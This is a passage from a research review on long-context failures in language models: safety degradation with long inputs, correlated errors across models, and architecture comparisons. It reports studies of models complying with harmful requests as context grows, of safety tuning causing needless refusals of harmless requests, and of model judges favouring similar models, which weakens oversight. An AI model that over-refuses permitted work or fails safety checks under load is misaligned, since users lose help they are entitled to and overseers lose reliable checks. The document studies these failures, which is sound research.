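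However, most of that gap arises because making a request implicit changes the task. Only the further loss as context is added, which averages about 13 points, is a capacity-exhaustion failure. Nearly all of that loss appears by 16,000 tokens, and it barely changes between 16,000 and 64,000.

This loss is not universal either. Averaged over the three versions, 12 of the 15 models became less safe between no added context and 64,000 tokens, two became safer, and one barely changed. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b lost 51 points, while the company's GPT-5.2 lost 7. The scoring may have hidden some failures, because Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request. Confused or incomplete answers counted as safe, so a model could look safer in long contexts just because it was less capable.

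### Training on long and difficult cases

If the cause is a lack of long examples in safety tuning, adding them should help more than adding other safety examples. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with *LongSafety*, a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens (Lu and colleagues' benchmark has the same name). Training on it raised the long-context safety scores of all six small models they tried by between 3 and 15 points.

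They then compared several kinds of safety data on two of the models. Each mixture in the table also included the same general training on long documents. Scores are the percentage of safe choices on a multiple-choice test with long inputs.

| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF, an ordinary short dataset | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails, another short dataset | 46.4 | 50.8 |
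| LongSafety's questions without the long text | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety's questions with the long text | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Ordinary short safety data hardly helped, even when combined with general training on long documents. Huang and colleagues conclude that long-context safety needs its own training. But in the fourth row, the same questions and answers without the long text produced more than 60 percent of the full improvement in both models. So the kind of question mattered at least as much as the length, which fits the results for implied requests.

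The benefit also extended beyond the training material. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 46.4 to 69.4 percent on types of task not in its training, and from 49.6 to 64.6 percent with inputs of 128,000 tokens, four times the training limit. The gains in real use could be smaller, because picking the safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe reply.

More recently, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them better also stayed aligned for longer. It gives no figures. If this account is right, part of the safety problem was a memory problem, and the general causes of failure in long inputs would be a better place to look for its source than shared safety tuning.

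ChatGPT's responses in long conversations have improved too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described retraining with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of over 95 percent reliability in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update for cases in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The update combined new training with short notes about earlier warning signs, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

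Fixes don't always require training. *LongGuard* (2026) studies guard models, which are separate systems that check text for harmful content. These models also fail on long inputs, and the paper's remedies work at runtime without changing the models' weights. A guard model can classify text without writing a refusal, so a habit of opening with "I cannot" is unlikely to cause its failures.

### The price in needless refusals

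A model can score well on safety by refusing nearly everything, so a repair is convincing only if the model still answers harmless requests. Huang and colleagues found no general loss of ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one point in all six models. But they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests with long inputs, where a side effect of the repair would be most likely to appear.

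OpenAI's check was closer to ordinary use. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the safety notes. That is reassuring about typical conversations, but it is weak evidence about harder cases, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist with a long, violent manuscript.

There is some reason to expect safety tuning to have harmful side effects. Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals and then knowledge refusals, and also in the reverse order. When safety came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost a good deal of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When safety came second, they kept most of their ability and still refused when they should. Maskey and colleagues also reduced needless refusals while keeping legitimate ones, by adjusting a model's internal state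 as it answered. The side effects therefore seem to depend on the method, but neither study measured them after safety training on long inputs.

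## The view that hard inputs explain the agreement

According to the deflationary view, if some inputs are hard for any system, the fact that different language models fail on them doesn't alone show a common defect in the models' design, data or safety tuning. Similarly, when two students who have never met both miss the hardest question on an exam, that isn't a reason to suspect them of copying.

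### Why independent systems fail together

Engineers met this problem decades before language models. To make critical software more reliable, they can have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, they would rarely fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent.

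Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let f(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[f], the average of f over all inputs. Now choose two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability f(x), regardless of what the other does, so both fail with probability f(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of f². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

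P(both fail) = E[f²] = (E[f])² + Var(f)

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose two programs each fail with probability 0.02 on half the inputs and 0.38 on the other half, so each fails 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent on any given input, both fail on 0.04 percent of the easy inputs and 14.44 percent of the hard ones, an average of 7.24 percent. If their failures were independent over the whole set of inputs, both would fail on only 4 percent. The extra 3.24 percentage points equal the variance of the failure probability across inputs, 0.18².

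Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by treating one program's failure as evidence about the input. The input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In this example, 95 percent of failures happen on the hard half of the inputs, and the other program's chance of failure rises from 20 to 36 percent once we know the first has failed.

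Rare failures aren't necessarily independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they made up a plausible case in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures and even the hardest inputs cause only 10 percent of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 0.02 percent. Two such programs would fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

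Experiments also found dependence between the failures of different program versions. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and firmly rejected independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same kind of test to programs that AI agents had written. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

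The picture changes if two groups of developers find different inputs hard. A later extension of the theory, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gives each group, A and B, its own failure probabilities:

P(both fail) = E[f_A] · E[f_B] + Cov(f_A, f_B)

The covariance can be negative. If A fails with probability 0.38 and B with probability 0.02 on half of the inputs, and these probabilities are swapped on the other half, A and B fail together only 0.76 percent of the time.

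The dispute is over how to interpret a high covariance between Llama and Qwen in this formula. It could mean that some inputs are hard for any system, or that the two families share a weakness that makes those inputs hard for them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the second possibility for AI models that write and check software. What these models share from training also helps determine which problems are hard for them.

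### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of over 350 models, mainly by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models agreed on 60 percent of their joint errors, while random choice would give one third. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed on 42.3 percent of their joint errors, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

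Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense can't explain this result, because the measure counts only questions that both models failed. The deflationary view also requires the assumption that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This is quite plausible, since exam writers try to include tempting wrong answers. If one wrong option attracted three-quarters of the errors on every HELM question, two models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both failed.

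More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both miss. If both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, that rises to about 74 percent. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face.

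Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. But strong models get the straightforward questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with a trap or a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so good models appear to share a mistake.

Tempting wrong answers don't explain all of the agreement, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Agreement that close would be very surprising if the models had only the questions in common.

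*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that accounts for some wrong answers being tempting. For each question, it measures how often other models' wrong answers coincide, then looks for agreement beyond that level. This is fairer to the view that hard inputs explain the agreement, but it may be too generous. If every model learned the same misconception from the same web pages, that would raise the baseline, and the resulting agreement would be wrongly attributed to the question.

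### A similarity score that adjusts for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is how often the two models would pick the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is how often two imaginary models with the same average accuracy as the real ones would agree if they were equally likely to get every question right and, when wrong, equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. A score of 0 means the real models agree no more than the imaginary ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

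Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The rise was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, which suggests that later training contributes to it.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by these scores, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging may well mark the mistake as correct, whatever caused them both to make it.

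The imaginary models don't allow for differences in difficulty, so programs can get a positive CAPA score even if they share nothing except the questions. For example, the two programs that fail on 2 percent of easy inputs and 38 percent of hard ones would score 0.12 if they answered questions with four options and chose at random among the wrong options when they failed.

To check for this, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right. They found about the same similarity between models at each level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. This is some evidence against the view that hard inputs explain the agreement, since questions within a group are roughly equally hard. But their measure of difficulty comes from the models themselves, so a question would also count as hard if most models shared the same blind spot.

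They also ran a small comparison of designs, testing a Mamba model and a transformer from the Falcon3 family against Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two transformers of similar size and accuracy from other developers. The table shows the CAPA scores.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
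| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models err differently, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. The Mamba model was more similar to its sibling, the Falcon transformer, than to Llama or Mistral. But in all four comparisons with outside models, its similarity score was less than half the Falcon transformer's, so architecture may matter more than their conclusion suggests. It's hard to be confident either way, because the comparisons used only one Mamba model, in two versions, and the scores were so low.

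### Forecasts and rough estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and reports a mean error correlation of 0.77. It compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because the outcome that all the errors share can produce a correlation this high by itself. Suppose two people ignore the questions and write down random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the outcomes are yes (counted as 1) and half are no (0). The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's random forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

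(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

In this calculation, random forecasts with nothing in common produce almost the same figure as the reported 0.77, so we can't use that figure to determine whether the models are independent. The calculation doesn't show that they are independent, because real forecasts aren't random. The study has no null model that accounts for the difficulty of the questions.

Another of its results is evidence against difficulty as the whole explanation. The average squared error was between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models but only 0.084 for the crowd of human forecasters on the same questions. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, so well-informed people could predict many of the questions better than chance. However, the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only the question's title and background.

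*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models' rough estimates of quantities, averaging each model's repeated answers to separate its consistent error on a question from random variation. These consistent errors had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Models tend to guess too low when the true quantity is huge, which would produce some of this agreement, but the correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the answer.

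A hard question can explain why every model is far off, but it doesn't by itself explain why they are all too high. A faulty answer key isn't the main reason either. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the key's answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other models, so the cause seems to be something most of the models share or something misleading in the questions.

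### Adding difficulty to the null model

Every figure for agreement depends on a null model, an assumption about how often models would agree if they failed independently. Agreement above that level is called excess correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much the excess depends on the choice of null model. The paper partly re-examines Nikhil Garg's own earlier work, since he also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

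Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method for analyzing exams. It estimates a skill for each test taker and a difficulty for each question from the same table of results:

P(correct) = Φ(a·s + d)

Here s is the model's skill, d is how easy the question is, and a is how much skill matters on that question. Φ turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The researchers subtracted this prediction from each actual score (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and measured whether the differences were correlated across models. For multiple-choice questions, they treated each option as a separate item so that the null model could account for some wrong answers being tempting.

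Jo and colleagues applied it to the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Correlations were strongly positive under three null models that left out question difficulty, including those of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The negative values probably come from the fitting method rather than from models avoiding one another's mistakes. Fitting a difficulty to each question makes that question's residuals nearly cancel out, so if one model is above the prediction, others have to be below it.

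Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single small Llama model. After correcting for guesses, Ali found only a marginal excess, linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

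*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.84 among its top models after controlling for each question's average score. But the study had only ten models and 62 questions, and the models fell into a strong group and a weak group. If the two groups find different questions hard, controlling for the average score won't fully remove the effect of difficulty, and the strong models will still correlate with each other.

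### Why a uniform group looks independent

The first experiment by Jo and colleagues seems to confirm that hard inputs explain the agreement, but their second shows how that result could be misleading. If ten exact copies of one model were tested, all ten would get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Item response theory can explain this perfectly by treating the questions they get right as very easy and the ones they get wrong as very hard. This leaves no agreement unexplained, so the ten copies look independent.

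Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analyzed only the forests, the excess correlation looked like noise. As they added other kinds of model, and then 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random, the similarity among the forests appeared, and questions that had seemed hard for every model turned out to be hard mainly for forests.

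The same thing happened on HELM, where OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when analyzed alone but correlated when models from other companies were added. So the low correlation across all of HELM may mean that the models are independent once we allow for difficulty, or that they are all so alike that their shared weaknesses are mistaken for difficulty.

The table of right and wrong answers can't show which reading is correct, because both predict the same table. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that for any pattern of joint failures, there is some null model in which the failures are independent. Their proof gives each question a hidden list of failure probabilities, one per model, and sets each probability to 0 or 1 to match what happened. That null model is too contrived to use in research, but it shows that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can account for any agreement. In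 practice, the excess correlation fell toward zero as Jo and colleagues added dimensions of skill to the null model, up to 64.

They therefore recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, testing a varied set of models, and checking whether the result survives other reasonable choices. With two dimensions of skill instead of one, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These seemed to match where the models came from, such as their family or developer, but matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real similarity beyond what difficulty explains. The HELM models showed no such clusters, which again fits both readings.

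Human performance on the same inputs could help as evidence from outside the table. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) notes that hardness depends on the observer. The examples that every system in that study misclassified didn't appear to be harder for humans. If people find an input easy and every model fails on it, it is wrong to describe the input as "hard for any system."

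Some overload results already allow such a comparison, either with people or with another computer system. People stay accurate on the long Stroop lists that GPT-4o failed on, so those lists aren't hard for everyone. In the largest retrieval tests by Gollapudi and colleagues, the conventional search model still did well on HotpotQA when their own model failed, but both did badly on MS MARCO. The hard-input view therefore explains much of the decline on MS MARCO but almost none of it on HotpotQA.

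### What a test of overload would need

The studies of agreement used ordinary exam questions, estimates and forecasts. None added load to a fixed task, so they can't show whether overload makes models fail on the same inputs. Testing that would require each model to answer the same questions with and without added load.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this view. Models took a graduate economics exam in which each task came with and without a red herring, and they separately rated how difficult each version was. Without the red herring, accuracy was about 67 percent on the half of the tasks that models rated easiest and 38 percent on the quarter they rated hardest. The red herring reduced accuracy most where models were most confident. This could be partly because they had less accuracy to lose on the hard tasks, so the study repeated its analysis after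 excluding tasks that a model rarely solved even without the red herring.

An overload version would also need a null model for the new failures, meaning the questions that a model gets right in plain form and wrong under load. In the earlier example, two models each lose 20 of 90 questions under load and would share four or five of those losses by chance. If 30 of the questions are borderline, and load makes each model fail 60 percent of those and 3 percent of the rest, each model still loses about 20, but the two now share about 11 without having a common defect. In that case, only an overlap well above 11 would suggest something beyond shared difficulty.

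Researchers would have to ask each question several times to find the borderline ones, since a single correct answer could be luck. They would also need models from separate pretraining runs, preferably with different designs, so that they don't mistake one family's weakness for a hard question. People would have to attempt both the plain and the loaded prompts, because load can make an easy question hard for humans too.

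## Does the failure survive a change of architecture?

If attention causes capacity-exhaustion failures, models without attention should avoid them, or at least fail in a different way. Several models now use little or no attention, and a few of them were trained on the same text as an ordinary transformer, so the training data can't explain differences between the two. Models without any attention generally perform worse on crowded prompts than transformers do, and models that combine the two designs often perform best.

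### A memory of fixed size

A recurrent model such as Mamba keeps its running summary of the text in a memory of fixed size, called the state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the rule by which each Mamba layer updates its state:

new state = e^(Δ·A) · old state + Δ·B · x

Here x is the layer's input for the current token, A is a set of learned negative numbers, B determines where in the state the new information goes, and Δ is the gate. A large Δ brings e^(Δ·A) close to zero, so the new token replaces most of the old state, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged. The layer computes Δ and B from the current token, so in principle it can record the important tokens and skip the rest.

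Attention stores a key and a value for every token instead of a summary, so its memory grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while the recurrent layer in their model needs about one mebibyte for text of any length.

A recurrent model can run out of capacity. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values. There are 2^m different lists of m bits, so if m is larger than b, at least two lists must leave the model in the same state. From then on it gives the same answers for both, so it will be wrong about one of them if asked for a bit on which they differ. Exact recall of arbitrary text must therefore fail once the text contains more information than the state can hold. Attention keeps every token, so it doesn't have this problem, but it has to divide a fixed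 amount of weight among them.

The counting limit is far above the point where real models fail. One of NVIDIA's Mamba-2 models has 56 layers, each with a state of about a million numbers, or roughly 940 million bits in total at 16 bits per number. A random ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, so the model could memorize about 28 million of them under the counting limit. In practice, it starts to make mistakes with phone books of a few dozen entries.

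Part of the reason is that a layer adds new entries on top of old ones. It can keep two entries completely separate only if their B vectors are at right angles. B has 128 numbers in this model, so at most 128 B vectors can all be at right angles to each other. Beyond that, entries in the same part of the state start to mix.

### The same data with and without attention

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison with matched data. At NVIDIA, the team trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then used 3.5 trillion tokens to train a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers.

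One test gave the models a phone book and then asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training window. Both Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, and the longer training raised Mamba-2's limit only to about 1,000. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

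The models were also tested on RULER, a standard set of long-context tests. Some of its tests hide one fact in filler, and others surround it with similar facts filed under different keys. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of each kind for the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

| Model and prompt length | One fact in filler | One fact among rivals |
|---|---|---|
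| Mamba-2, 4,000 tokens | 100, 98, 83 | 40, 14, 5.5 |
| Transformer, 4,000 tokens | 100, 100, 75 | 99.5, 94, 58 |
| Hybrid, 4,000 tokens | 100, 100, 96 | 89.5, 95.5, 96 |
| Transformer, 32,000 tokens | 100, 99, 76.5 | 71, 58, 41 |
| Hybrid, 32,000 tokens | 100, 100, 97 | 84, 76.5, 81.5 |

Mamba-2 handled filler about as well as the transformer did, but its performance collapsed when similar entries competed with the target. The transformer showed a milder version of the same pattern at 32,000 tokens. The failure therefore also occurs in a model without attention, and it begins much earlier there. The causes probably differ, since a recurrent state blurs similar entries together while attention splits its weight between them.

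Because both designs learned from the same text, the comparison can show that a change of design moves the breaking point, as it clearly does here. It can't explain why both designs are weak against rivals, though, since that text may have given both of them little practice at handling rivals.

The hybrid's lead over the transformer is less clear than it looks. Across all 13 RULER tests at 32,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 69.9 percent and the transformer 56.5. Nearly half of that gap comes from one test, following a chain of variables, on which the transformer scored 0.35 percent because it tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt. Position encoding also differed between the models. The transformer used rotary encoding, which Waleffe and colleagues had to stretch for longer texts, and the hybrid used none.

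On questions from HotpotQA, the result depended on the distractors. The 32,000-token transformer scored 48.2 and the hybrid 41.9 when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, but the hybrid led 38.5 to 35 when they came from HotpotQA. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents disrupt the Mamba layers, perhaps because the long training texts consisted of unrelated documents joined together. If so, the way the training data was assembled caused a weakness that appeared mainly in one architecture.

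### Knowing in advance what to look for

A small memory should matter much less when the question comes before the text, because the model then needs to keep only one phone number, or about 33 bits. When Waleffe and colleagues put the question first, the Mamba models improved but still fell behind the transformer well before 4,096 tokens.

Yarden and colleagues looked for the reason in two Mamba-2 models, one from NVIDIA and a coding model from Mistral. They found that putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books. The word adds at most two tokens and doesn't change the size of the memory, so the memory must already have been large enough.

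The researchers then changed the gates directly. They ran each phone book with and without the extra word, and copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the run with the word into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level with the word. Copying the values the other way lowered accuracy to the level without the word. When they made the gates for those ten digits larger, accuracy was nearly perfect. The model could hold the number but normally didn't write it into the state strongly enough.

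The problem seems to be timing. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the right entry from the others using the model's internal values at each layer. The classifiers could do this after one or two layers with the extra word, but needed nearly ten without it. In that case, the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference, and by then some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it.

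Even in a design with a literal capacity, a failure that looks like exhaustion can have another cause. Yarden and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause, since ordinary text mostly rewards using nearby words. They didn't retrain a model to check, and all their tests used artificial lists.

### Olmo 3 and its hybrid twin

The best open pair, which is more recent, is Olmo 3 7B and a hybrid version of it built by Merrill and colleagues, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI. The hybrid replaces Olmo 3's short-range attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, and keeps the full-attention layers. It has nearly the same number of parameters and was pretrained similarly, on about 6 trillion tokens.

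| Model and method for extending its context | RULER at 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

YaRN stretches the model's position encoding to cover longer texts, and DroPE removes the encoding. With YaRN in both models, the transformer lost 24.9 points between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens and the hybrid lost 15.9. Switching the hybrid to DroPE cut its loss to 7.2 points. So changing how the hybrid handled position reduced the loss about as much as the recurrent layers did.

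The two models' training also differed. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on an extra 50 billion tokens of long texts, while the hybrid got 100 billion. The hybrid also had a slightly different data mixture in the middle of its training. These differences could account for some of its advantage. Both models have the same share of full-attention layers, so the comparison shows what recurrence adds to attention but not what happens without attention.

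Merrill and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, and here the designs did fail differently. When the task was to track swaps between variables, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed almost perfect. The recurrent model got worse at looking up one item in a list of bits when the list was long, but the transformer and the hybrid stayed perfect. Only the hybrid remained accurate when a task combined the swaps with a lookup.

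Theory predicts this split. Under a standard but unproven conjecture about computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily many such changes in one pass. The original Mamba can't either, so recurrence alone isn't enough. CogniLoad's puzzles also consist of long lists of changes, so part of the decline there may come from this limit rather than from attention dilution.

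*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) converted small Qwen and Llama models into hybrids and found that RULER scores rose steadily with the number of attention layers kept. If attention were the main source of the failure, keeping fewer of those layers should have raised scores. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) halved the recurrent state of two models. Long-context retrieval got worse in the purely recurrent model but not in Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid, which suggests that the attention layers do most of the recall.

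A better test would compare a leading transformer with an equally strong model that has no attention, but such a model may not exist. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models that use this kind of recurrent layer combine it with some form of attention. Among smaller models, Falcon Mamba has no attention and had about as much pretraining as Olmo Hybrid. Its RULER score fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to zero at 64,000. Its training data differed from Olmo Hybrid's, so its architecture may not be the only reason for the drop.

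### Changing attention without removing it

Another way to test the attention view is to keep attention but stop it from spreading. Softmax gives every token some weight, however irrelevant. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced it with a function called entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. In the version they used, a token with score s gets the weight

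(s/2 − τ)² if s/2 is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

where the function sets the threshold τ so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the relevant token scores 3 and every other token scores 0. Then entmax's threshold τ is 0.5, the relevant token gets a weight of (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1, and the rest get zero, whether there are ten of them or a million. With softmax and 1,000 competitors, the relevant token would get only 2 percent of the weight. But if one rival also scores 3, entmax gives each of the two a weight of one half. So entmax should help a lot when the competing tokens are irrelevant filler, and much less when they score close to the relevant one.

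Vasylenko and colleagues also let each attention head learn how much to sharpen or soften its scores as the prompt grows. They call the combination ASEntmax. They trained tiny models to find the value paired with a given key in texts of 64 tokens, then tested them on texts 1,024 times as long. Softmax was right 3.0 percent of the time, entmax alone 9.3 percent, and ASEntmax 95.3 percent. The wrong pairs in this test have the same format as the right one, so ASEntmax can handle some competing pairs, at least when their keys are easy to tell apart. When sorting a list, however, every method they tried scored zero at eight times the training length.

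The gains shrank in a more realistic test. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on ordinary text in windows of 2,048 tokens. In RULER's simplest test, which places one fact in a 16,000-token prompt, the ASEntmax model found the fact 97.4 percent of the time and the softmax model 0.8 percent. In a harder version with 8,000 tokens, the scores were 25.4 percent and zero. Reducing dilution clearly helps a model handle prompts longer than those it was trained on, but something else still causes failures.

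Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, tested a related method on larger models and included close rivals. DashAttention divides the prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and makes a short summary of each. It uses entmax to choose which blocks to read, then applies softmax within them. The number of blocks varies with the question, whereas two earlier methods, NSA and InfLLMv2, always choose a fixed number. Huang and colleagues adapted existing models to each method and tested them on prompts of 16,000 tokens. All the sparse methods skipped about three-quarters of the blocks. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters:

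| Method | One fact among rivals (three tests) | Average of all 13 RULER tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 98, 100, 96 | 85.3 |
| DashAttention | 98, 96, 86 | 83.6 |
| InfLLMv2 | 98, 82, 52 | 78.9 |
| NSA | 60, 34, 12 | 55.0 |

The first three methods all scored 100 with one fact in filler, so only the tests with rivals distinguish them. In those tests, DashAttention clearly beats the other sparse methods but not full attention. The scores are all multiples of 2, which suggests 50 prompts per test, so the largest gap between DashAttention and full attention is about five prompts. Still, if dilution were the main problem at this length, ignoring three-quarters of the prompt should have helped. BlockSearch did gain from changes to its attention, but with far longer prompts.

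One result suggests that training with sparse attention may improve how a model uses attention. When Huang and colleagues trained models with DashAttention and then ran them with full attention, the average RULER score rose from 85.3 to 86.7 for the largest model and from 66.6 to 70.4 for the smallest. The gain for the largest model is small enough to be chance.

### A harm detector that works in other designs

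None of these comparisons involve refusals, which might depend on attention in some other way. But a test of harm detectors suggests that at least one part of refusal doesn't depend on attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a simple detector to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the internal state of a transformer, Llama 3.1 8B. They then used it on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention.

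Two models can represent the same distinction along different directions, so the detector has to be translated from one model to the other. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through both models and calculated the rotation that best lined up their internal states. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create a match by stretching or bending one model's representation to fit the other's.

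Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pairs of prompts with closely matched wording, the detector translated from Llama scored 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, the same as a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba. A detector that used only surface features of the text scored 0.54. The translated detector also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6, a recurrent model of another type, and in the hybrid Zamba2.

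Perfect scores can hide differences, so Bosco and Srinivasan also left out one category of prompts at a time and tested the detectors on it. Both detectors averaged 0.95 over the eight categories. On the hardest, Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78 and the one translated from Llama scored 0.75. As a check, they calculated the rotation from mismatched prompts, and the translated detector's score dropped to 0.33.

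The successful translation is a stronger result than the parallel fall. Both detectors read the internal state of the same model, so if Falcon-Mamba doesn't clearly separate the harmful prompts in a category, both will perform poorly on it. The parallel fall therefore doesn't show whether the same category is hard for Llama.

The shared representation is also useful in practice. When both detectors had only a few labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, the one from Llama caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, and the one built from scratch caught 62.8 percent. Both wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless prompts.

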